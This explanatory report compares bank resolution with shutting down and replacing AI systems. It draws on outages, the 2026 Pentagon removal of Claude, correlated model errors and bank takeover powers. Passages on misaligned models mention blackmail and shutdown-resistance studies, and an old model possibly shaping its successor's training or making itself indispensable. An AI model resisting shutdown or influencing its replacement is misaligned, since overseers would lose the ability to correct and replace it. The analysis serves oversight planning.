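A healthy bank can take over another bank's deposits, everyday payments and existing loans if it wants them and somebody covers the losses. Other institutions can take over market-making in calm markets. They cannot replace new credit for small firms for at least a year or so, or take over custody or clearing from a dominant provider within the hours or days that its customers can wait.

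When a failed bank is sold over a weekend, its deposit accounts are easier to transfer than its knowledge of borrowers. People who call banks replaceable usually have this kind of sale in mind, and they mistakenly judge the whole bank by its most replaceable function. The boatyard's owner has her money on Monday morning and her debit card works, but when she asks for her winter loan in November, nobody at the new bank knows her. An official who checked only the deposit accounts would miss this problem and record the sale as a complete success.

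Officials also shouldn't judge a whole bank by its least replaceable function. If nobody can take over its clearing business in time, they have a reason to keep that business going, but not to save the bank's property loans, shareholders or chief executive. Assessing each function separately can therefore make officials more willing to let most of a bank fail.

So the second proposed difference is weaker on the banking side than it first appears. Another bank can take over deposits, but that would not have helped the dealers waiting for their securities in 1985. A fair comparison with AI has to match a bank's routine work with an AI system's routine work, and its hardest work with the system's hardest.

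The weekend sale also replaced less of the bank than the analogy requires. First Citizens took over as United Fidelity's owner and kept its staff, branches and software. A new owner is enough when the problem is bad loans and the people who approved them. If the insurers' claims model were misaligned, selling it to a new provider would leave the same model reading the claims.

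## Checking whether other systems or people can take over an AI's work

An insurer that switches off its claims model can turn to another provider's model, an older model, an open-weight model (one whose learned numbers, called weights, are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it), or people. The second proposed difference between banks and AI systems depends on how well these substitutes work. Most of the evidence on this comes from interruptions that lasted hours or days.

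### Switching to another provider's model

Many software developers already move between models freely. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many companies. Customers adopted new models within weeks, and many apps used several models at once. An app that already sends part of its work to a second model has a replacement known to work for at least that part.

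However, the models were not interchangeable. Some new releases took customers from rivals, while others mainly attracted new customers, and Fradkin concludes that the models differ significantly in kind as well as in quality. His preliminary study, from April 2025, covers customers who chose to buy through a marketplace, perhaps because they wanted to be able to switch. Firms that buy directly from one provider and build their software around its model would probably find it harder to switch.

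The insurer might need only an afternoon to start sending claims to a new model, but checking the results would take much longer. Its programmers would have to rewrite the instructions for the new model, make sure the payment and fraud software could still read the output, and compare the two models' decisions on thousands of old claims. If the new model rejected 2 percent more claims, someone would have to work out which model was right.

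The rival also has to be working when the insurer needs it. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed at about the same time, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor. Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* reports that the timing raised suspicions of a problem in shared internet infrastructure, though nobody had confirmed a common cause.

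Providers that compete for customers can still depend on the same suppliers. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) built a registry of 5,868 AI service outages from 2025 and 2026. Among outages of one to 24 hours for which model providers gave a cause, 27 percent were due to a cloud service the provider relied on and 19 percent to overload. Few providers give causes, so these shares are rough. Overload would be a particular danger if a very popular model stopped and all its users turned to the same few rivals. A rival with room for one of those customers may not have room for all of them, a problem that also arises when banks are "too many to fail".

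### Falling back on an older or open-weight model

An insurer that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't need a provider's permission to use it. An older model from the insurer's current provider is a less dependable fallback, because the provider can retire it.

Another system or a person may be less capable than the model they replace. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best available models by about three months on average. That gap changes with each major release, and an average across many tests is a poor guide to any one job. If last year's models could read claims well enough, an open-weight model that matches them can take over that work. The lag is a problem when a firm has given an AI work that only the newest models can do.

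A firm without suitable hardware would have to rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tested six open models on the live services of competing hosts and found that the same model varied sharply in quality, speed and availability from host to host. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict availability or answer quality.

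One host's copy of a model performed almost normally on knowledge questions but extremely badly on multi-step reasoning. An insurer that tried it on a few simple questions would have noticed nothing wrong, then had trouble with claims that depend on how three policy clauses interact. The insurer therefore has to test a fallback model on its own claims, through the host it would use.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

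Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban as a natural experiment. Using data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they compared the change in output in Italy with the change in Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

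That figure counts only software releases, which are rare. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of the users in the sample released something, and the ban reduced this by about 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain across four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italian users closed fewer issues (reports of faults or requests for changes).

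Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the 2023 version of ChatGPT gave these programmers faulty code that they struggled to correct, though it may just have distracted them. Citing the 50 percent fall as a measure of dependence on AI means relying on a result that Kreitmeir and Raschky have since superseded.

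The revised result doesn't show that people can easily do without AI either. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, so programmers had had little time to forget how to work without it. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available, and Italians could bypass the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. *Beyond Code* (2025) also points out that the study covers only the immediate aftermath. Italy lost one new tool among several for a few weeks, which is very different from losing a system that a whole industry has used for five years.

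### What service outages show

Wu studied more recent outages, from 2025 and 2026, by matching the outage registry to the records of Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people run automated trading programs. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new program and every trade the program makes, so Wu could examine writing software separately from using it.

On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to about 67 percent of normal, and two days later it was 66 percent. On the third day it rose above normal, which could mean that traders were catching up on delayed work or could be chance. Releases of contracts unrelated to trading did not fall significantly, so the outages do not seem to have coincided with a general lull.

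Programs already in use mostly kept running during outages. Trades that exploit price differences between exchanges continued at 99 percent of their usual rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were less frequent, and Wu could not establish why.

The trading programs kept running because the AI had only helped to write them. They didn't use it while trading, since they have to decide on a trade within milliseconds and a large language model takes seconds to reply. So it matters whether a firm uses AI to write its software or runs the AI inside that software. The insurer runs its model inside the claims process, so claims stop when the model does. If the model had instead written an ordinary program that applied fixed rules, the insurer could switch the model off and keep paying claims, though it would still have to check the code for anything harmful.

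The blockchain does not show which AI service a trader uses, or whether the trader switched to another during an outage. But fewer new programs appeared in hours when OpenAI was down, even though rivals were often available, so many traders probably waited, which makes sense when the service should be back by evening. A long stoppage would push more people to switch, but it would also do more damage, because work that can wait eight hours may not be able to wait eight weeks. Outages are therefore a poor guide to how many people would switch after a permanent shutdown and how much damage it would do.

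Short outages are common enough to give firms some practice at moving an AI's work to other systems or people. Zahn's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (2026) reports 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude over the 90 days to early September. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites figures from Ookla, which tracks internet performance, showing that days of heavy disruption across four major AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla counted a day as heavily disrupted when users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems, so part of the increase may come from user growth.

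A firm whose model fails for an hour every few weeks soon learns which of its other programs depend on it. A more reliable model gives the firm fewer chances to learn this, so its dependence can grow unnoticed. Deliberate removals, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 and the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 that June, are closer than outages to the decision officials would face over a misaligned system.

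### Whether people can still do the work

The people expected to take over an AI's work may have left, lost the necessary skills or never learned them. In the 2026 study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without large language models and keep a diary. Participants put off tasks, gave some up and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. One junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

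All ten participants thought that using the models had held back their skills. Some turned to coworkers for help and found them more useful than the AI. Oh and colleagues caution against treating the difficulties as a decline in individual skill, because the participants had reorganised their work around a tool that suddenly disappeared. The study illustrates what can happen but can't establish how common it is, because it relied on self-reports from ten people chosen for their dependence on AI.

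*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared about 1,400 examinations done without the software, some from the three months before its introduction and some from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

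That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors within a few months. But nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the kind of patient examined without AI could explain some of it. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice.

Using AI can also make people better at a job. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), which found that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it failed, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Whether workers learn from AI or lose skill probably depends on how much of the task they still do themselves. An insurance clerk who only approves finished decisions gets little practice, unlike a support worker who reads a suggestion and then answers the customer.

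For the insurers, the number of claims staff may matter more than their skill. If four-fifths of them have left, the rest could be as skilled as ever and still process only a fraction of the claims. New recruits would also need someone to train them.

### When the replacement has the same flaw

When First Independence took over Metropolitan's deposits, nobody had to worry that a built-in flaw shared by both banks would lead it to make the same bad loans. A replacement AI, however, may have the same flaw as the original, because rival providers train models on much of the same text with similar methods, and some models are derived directly from others. Replacing one AI with another can therefore keep a service going without restoring human control.

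Different AI models can make many of the same mistakes. If two models picked independently and at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much higher agreement. Two models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer to 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong in one set of tests. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent of theirs, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, so rival models may become less useful for checking each other as they improve.

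Asking several models and taking the majority answer does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested that approach on legal questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

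A model's confidence is not a reliable warning of shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison covered only 46 questions, some of which may have been faulty, and not all of its results were statistically significant.

An insurer could measure this overlap before choosing a replacement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which in simplified form is:

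**Shared failure = cases where both models give the same wrong answer ÷ cases where at least one is wrong**

Suppose an insurer's staff check 1,000 old claims by hand. The current model is wrong on 50 and the proposed replacement on 40, including 30 that both get wrong in the same way. At least one model is wrong on 50 + 40 − 30, or 60 claims, so the shared failure rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50 percent. The replacement makes fewer mistakes, but it would repeat 30 of the 50 the insurer wanted to get rid of.

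All these tests concern mistakes, but a misaligned model could answer every question correctly. Models from several developers misbehaved in Anthropic's blackmail study, but some models were far more obedient than others in the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues. The insurer therefore can't assume that changing provider will remove a dangerous tendency, though it might.

A successor from the same provider deserves more suspicion because developers often use existing models to write training examples for new ones or to grade their answers. If the old model is misaligned, this may give it a chance to shape its replacement.

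People are the most independent substitute for a model because they don't share its training. But a recruit who learned to assess claims by studying the model's past decisions may have learned its mistakes too.

### One model under many firms

A shared flaw also matters for the whole economy. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue that AI agents are becoming a common base for many firms. They point out that financial stability depends on most trouble staying within one institution, so that the others can absorb it. If many firms build agents on the same underlying model, a single fault reaches all of them, and adding more firms or agents does not spread the risk.

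Suppose ten insurers each use an AI model that has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault this year. If the models are different and fail independently, the chance that at least five insurers have a serious fault in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten use the same model and a fault affects every copy, the chance that all ten have one is 1 in 20. Each insurer's own risk is 5 percent in both cases, so no insurer would notice the difference by examining only its own model.

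Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this common risk, and that regulators must limit dependence on any one model in advance. Their argument is mathematical and uses illustrative numbers, and their strongest results assume harm that nobody can intercept or reverse. There is a little evidence of a similar effect among small investors. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses unexpected ChatGPT outages to argue that AI turns investors' scattered errors, which would otherwise largely cancel out, into a shared risk.

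### How to judge a particular system

Anyone assessing an AI system should ask which substitute would take over each part of its work, how long the substitute would need, and whether anyone has tested it under realistic conditions. The answers can differ across parts of the work within one firm, as they did within a bank.

Suppose an insurer receives 20,000 claims a day, of which 5,000 are urgent, such as those from people whose homes are flooded. It has kept enough trained staff to process 6,000 a day, and it would need 60 days to connect and check another provider's model. If it switches off the current model, its staff can handle all the urgent claims and 1,000 of the others each day throughout the switch. The other 14,000 a day have to wait, so after 60 days the backlog is 840,000 claims and many customers are angry. If the new model can then process 34,000 claims a day, it clears the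 backlog in another 60 days.

Without those staff, the insurer would have to use the rival model on urgent claims within days, before anyone could check whether it shared the old one's flaw. So staff and a rival model are more useful together than either is alone.

A plan like this needs a drill in which the insurer switches the model off for several days. The drill would show whether staff can manage 6,000 claims a day or only 2,000, and whether some forgotten program that depends on the model stops working. People should run the drill and record the results without the model's help.

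Easy switching today does not prove that switching will be easy later. A test in the first year with the model can correctly show that the insurer could change provider in a month. By the fifth year, that result is out of date because the insurer has lost its trained staff and built other software around the model. The other insurers may also have chosen the same provider, leaving rival providers with too little capacity to take them all.

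Switching can also become easier, for example if providers adopt common formats or open-weight models catch up. The insurer should therefore date each test result and repeat the test whenever it gives the model new work or lets more staff go.

Many firms today could probably replace an AI system with another model and keep their service running, much as a bank's customers can move their deposits elsewhere. The banking analogy is weaker when the system is shut down for misalignment, because the most convenient replacement is another AI that may have the same problem. An official who checks only whether claims are still getting paid could count the switch as a success while the danger remains.

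## A worked case: removing Claude from the Pentagon, February to October 2026

Between February and October 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems. Users can wait out an AI outage of a few hours, but Pentagon staff had orders to rebuild their work without Claude, and some waited anyway.

### The dispute and the order to stop

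American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its contractual restrictions but kept the two that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

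On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He said that if the company refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat suggests that the department expected Claude to be hard to do without. Amodei refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another provider.

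On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving his department for "no more than six months", and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, the date that the court record gives for both Hegseth's determination and his letter to Anthropic. The company received the letter on 4 March. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* instead puts the official notice on a Thursday, which would be 5 March.

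On 5 March the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, which gave them until 1 September. The department would allow exemptions where "no viable alternative exists". Such exemptions limit the damage from a removal, but they keep the system running where people depend on it most, and those would be the first places to worry about if the system were misaligned.

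Some civilian agencies needed only days to remove Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models left a week later. These agencies had probably built much less around Claude than the Pentagon had.

### What was quick and what was slow

Replacing the model itself was easy. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models." Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said staff used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent working alone. Claude sat on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon, so removing it did not by itself stop anything from working.

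The department also had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and the department made agreements with Google and xAI as well. OpenAI's terms soon became more like Anthropic's when, according to Scientific American, it added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public.

The software around the model was harder to replace. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source told Military Times that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of Maven. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

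Any replacement then needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Claude was the first model approved for classified networks, and until shortly before the dispute it was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. The department could therefore buy from rivals, but none of their models had been doing the same work for years.

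Staff also had to learn what mistakes the new models make. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that people would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected those who had built the most elaborate workflows to struggle most, though they also best understood the old model's faults.

### Why some staff held on

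A Pentagon technologist told Military Times that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. Others had gone back to working by hand, searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. One official thought the change wasteful but said that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". An IT contractor said career technical staff hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI.

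Some of the delay came from an expectation that the order wouldn't last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle within six months. That was a reasonable guess in early March. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Rebuilding a workflow could take months, and a settlement might make that work unnecessary.

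The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military also kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the blacklisting. Commanders at war had reason to keep a tool that worked until they trusted a replacement.

Sourbut had predicted this kind of resistance in *Can't we just unplug it?*, arguing that everything a removal would damage belongs to somebody. At the Pentagon, the resistance came from developers who would lose their agents and analysts who had deadlines to meet. They had their own reasons to resist, and there are no reports that Claude encouraged them.

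### Two court rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation under one of them, along with Trump's ban and the bar on contractors. Lin (2026) stated that the department did not have to use Claude and could switch to other providers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It was reluctant to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The department could therefore keep removing Claude while both cases went ahead.

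On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it publicly, and had given the company no chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers interference by "any person", so the majority did not have to find that Anthropic was hostile. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's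 conclusions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

The rulings on the two laws are compatible, but the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

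The lawsuits may have encouraged some staff to wait, but neither court made the department keep Claude. Lin wrote in March that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude".

### Forecasts and outcomes

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

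| Forecast or deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hegseth: no more than six months, so until 27 August | Missed by about five weeks |
| Chief information officer: 180 days, so until 1 September | Missed by about a month |
| Michael: "minimal" disruption | Some staff worked by hand, and Palantir had parts of Maven to rebuild |
| Joe Saunders, head of a defence software contractor: 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | The department stopped using Claude in about seven |

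Saunders's estimate looks too pessimistic, but it was for certifying a new system in place of an existing one. The department announced only that it no longer used Anthropic's products, which it could do without rebuilding every workflow that relied on them. A workflow no longer uses Claude if an analyst has abandoned it or now carries it out in Excel. The department may also have approved the new models faster than usual because its leaders badly wanted the change.

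Michael's forecast is harder to judge because "minimal" has no agreed measure. No military operation is known to have failed because of the change, but in March staff described extra work in their own jobs. Michael called the transition "great" in September, but he had a reason to say so, since he had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that justified excluding it.

He also said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. The models may have improved in between, and none of these remarks comes from a systematic comparison.

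Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. The department and Anthropic were still discussing whether to put Claude on that platform when their relationship broke down. Much of the gap therefore reflects the department's limits on what any model could do, rather than the removal of Claude.

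Michael did concede that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. With several models in use, staff will already know an alternative the next time the department wants to remove one, much as the insurers' fallback made a shutdown easier.

### How far the case applies to a misaligned system

The Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over who decides how the military may use it. The appeals court accepted that the department could reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic intended those constraints, and nobody in the case showed that Claude was misaligned.

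Several things made the removal easier than it would be with a misaligned system that had made itself indispensable. Anthropic offered to help. Rivals had models of similar quality and wanted the contract. There are no reports that Claude resisted, and with its limited connections it would have had little chance to. Undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was on the department's systems, though Michael had warned in his memo that the company might disable Claude during a war.

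Other conditions slowed the removal. Few companies need military security approval to change their software, or would have to change it during a war while their supplier was suing them. An insurer with good records and a tested alternative might remove a model in much less than seven months, so one large organisation's experience should not be treated as a minimum.

The department could also trust what it kept, because an ordinary program written with Claude's help was no more suspect after the quarrel than before it. Trade associations nevertheless told the court that their members did not know what to do about products containing work that Claude had helped with. The uncertainty would be much worse with a misaligned model, because someone would have to check each program for anything harmful before deciding whether to keep it.

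The biggest difference is that Claude kept working during the phase-out. Staff could test a new model beside the old one and postpone the most difficult changes. Officials who suspected Claude of misalignment would have had to choose between switching it off at once, before many of the replacements were ready, and leaving it on while they prepared. If they put the chance of serious harm at 1 percent for each month it stayed on, the total risk over seven months would be nearly 7 percent. The slow removal that spared the Pentagon much disruption would then be dangerous.

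### Seven months against a weekend

First Citizens took over United Fidelity in a weekend, while the Pentagon needed seven months to stop using one AI model. These were different tasks, so the gap in time doesn't by itself show that AI systems are far harder to replace than banks.

First Citizens took over the bank and put off moving the accounts to its own systems. The equivalent at the Pentagon would have been for another company to buy Claude and keep running it, which might have settled the dispute over contract terms.

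The Pentagon had to move work from one system to another, a step that First Citizens postponed. A closer banking precedent is JPMorgan's withdrawal from settling government securities, when dealers needed more than a year to move to BNY Mellon. The Pentagon was fairly quick by comparison.

The two periods also measure different things. A failed bank's customers wait a weekend for its branches to reopen. The Pentagon's seven months ran from the announcement to the end of use, and for most of that time Claude was still available to at least some of the people who needed it. If Hegseth had switched it off on 27 February, the comparable figure would have been how long each team went without a working replacement. That might have been a few days for teams that could use another model, and months for those with the most elaborate workflows.

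## What bank regulators can do, and what they did in 2023

Bank regulators often take over a failing bank, removing its owners and managers while keeping its branches open. The Pentagon could stop using Claude, but it did not take Claude over in this way. The third proposed difference between banks and AI systems is that regulators have the legal power to do this to banks but not to AI. On paper, they do have that power over banks. But in March 2023, when American and Swiss officials had to decide whether to use it on large banks during a panic, they partly backed away.

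### The powers, from licence to takeover

The table lists the main powers, roughly in the order in which American regulators use them.

| Power | What the authority gains control of |
|---|---|
| Licence | Whether a bank may open and stay open |
| Inspection | The bank's records, but none of its decisions |
| Order to stop a practice | One activity, such as a risky type of lending |
| Removal of managers | Who may hold a post at the bank |
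| Action on falling capital | Dividends and growth at first, later the choice of managers |
| Living will | Information, and some influence over how the group is organised |
| Receivership | The whole bank |
| Bridge bank | The failed bank's daily business until a sale |
| Orderly liquidation | The parent company of a financial group |
| Conversion of debt into capital | Who owns the bank afterwards, and which creditors take losses |

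Regulators' early powers leave a bank's owners in charge of most things. Federal law requires examiners to inspect most banks on site at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller, healthy ones. If they find an unsafe practice, the regulator can order the bank to stop, usually after a hearing. To remove a director, the regulator has to show that the director's misconduct harmed the bank or its depositors or enriched the director, and that it involved dishonesty or a disregard for the bank's safety.

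A supervisor who hopes a bank will recover may put off using these powers. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* therefore requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. The table gives the main thresholds but leaves out two narrower capital ratios. A bank that misses any one minimum drops a category.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | What follows |
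|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, and regulators limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by ordering a share sale or replacing managers |
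| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators generally have 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator |

The last threshold is above zero so that regulators can close a bank while it still has some capital left. They can delay only if they agree that another course would work better.

An ordinary company usually decides when to file for bankruptcy, and its managers often stay on while it reorganises. Only regulators can end a bank's charter, or licence, and appoint a receiver (Zhang 2026, *Too Scared to Use*, Iowa Law Review). Under the *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, the receiver, generally the FDIC, acquires "by operation of law" all the rights and powers of the bank and its shareholders, officers and directors. The receiver doesn't need their consent, and the shareholders cannot vote to reverse the takeover.

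The FDIC then has to choose the method that costs its insurance fund the least. Zhang counts 3,520 bank failures since 1933, and in about 71 percent of them the FDIC sold the bank's business to another bank. If the FDIC needs more time to find a buyer, it can set up a bridge bank, a temporary national bank that takes over the failed bank's contracts and keeps serving its customers.

### Reaching the parent company

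Receivership covers the insured bank, but a large financial group also contains companies that are not banks. *Reappraising Dodd-Frank’s Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017) reports that Lehman Brothers, one such group, held more than 900,000 derivatives positions when it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. Its trading partners could end their contracts immediately, and most of them tried to. Lehman and its partners then had to work out who owed what. In one case, Lehman claimed $484 million from a partner that claimed $217 million from Lehman.

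The Dodd-Frank Act created orderly liquidation authority, which extends the FDIC's powers to the parent company of such a group. The U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of the Corporation* gives the FDIC the failed company's books and records, along with the rights of the company and its shareholders, as in a bank receivership. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend using this authority, and the Treasury Secretary then decides in consultation with the President.

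The FDIC plans to take over only the parent company. The subsidiaries, including the bank, would pass to a bridge company and keep operating. The parent's shareholders and bondholders would be left with claims on the failed parent and would absorb the losses.

Suppose a parent company has $20 billion of shareholders' capital and $30 billion of long-term bonds, and its bank loses $25 billion. The loss wipes out the shareholders' $20 billion and $5 billion of what the bondholders are owed. The bondholders receive shares in a new company in place of the other $25 billion. The group starts again with $25 billion of capital, and depositors at the bank lose nothing. The FDIC can lend the new company cash from a temporary fund, but its capital comes from the bondholders.

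A living will describes in advance how such a failure would work. American banks file two kinds, which are easy to confuse:

- Under Dodd-Frank, the largest groups explain how the parent could go through ordinary bankruptcy without wider damage. Congress raised the size threshold from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion in 2018.
- Under a separate FDIC rule, large insured banks explain how the FDIC could take over and sell the bank itself.

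If regulators find a group's Dodd-Frank plan inadequate, they can raise its capital requirement or limit its growth. After two years they can make it sell businesses. Zhang cites a government audit of the early years that put the cost of planning at between $500,000 and $105 million a year for each firm.

### Why a legal order is enough to take over a bank

When the FDIC takes over a bank, it can gain control of billions of dollars in assets without moving any money, because most of a bank's assets are promises by other people to pay. If a shopkeeper owes the bank $200,000, the courts that would have made her pay the old owners will make her pay the FDIC, as receiver. The old owners can't keep collecting from her because a court would no longer recognise their claim.

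They can't reopen the bank elsewhere either, because they may not take deposits without a charter. The cashiers and programmers work for whoever has the legal right to run the bank, and its software runs the same way no matter who gives it instructions, so the staff and computers can carry on as before. United Fidelity's staff did so in November 2026.

A change of legal control does not stop depositors from leaving. Before the FDIC, winding down a failed bank took about six years and depositors got back only part of their money, so they ran at the first sign of trouble. Zhang points out that deposit insurance makes the modern weekend takeover possible.

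Bad timing can also spoil a legally sound takeover. In June 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt, a fairly small bank with a large currency business, in the middle of the working day. Other banks had already paid Herstatt their side of currency trades and were waiting for the dollars it owed them in New York later that day. They never received the dollars, and banks around the world began holding back payments to one another. The regulators had full control of Herstatt, and if they had waited a few hours to close it, the day's trades could have settled.

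National borders also limit regulators' power. A large banking group can have thousands of legal entities in dozens of countries, and an American order binds a foreign subsidiary only as far as foreign courts and regulators cooperate.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $200 billion of assets, and many of its customers were technology companies. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It held over 40 percent of its assets in bonds that it planned to keep until they matured, and these had lost value as interest rates rose.

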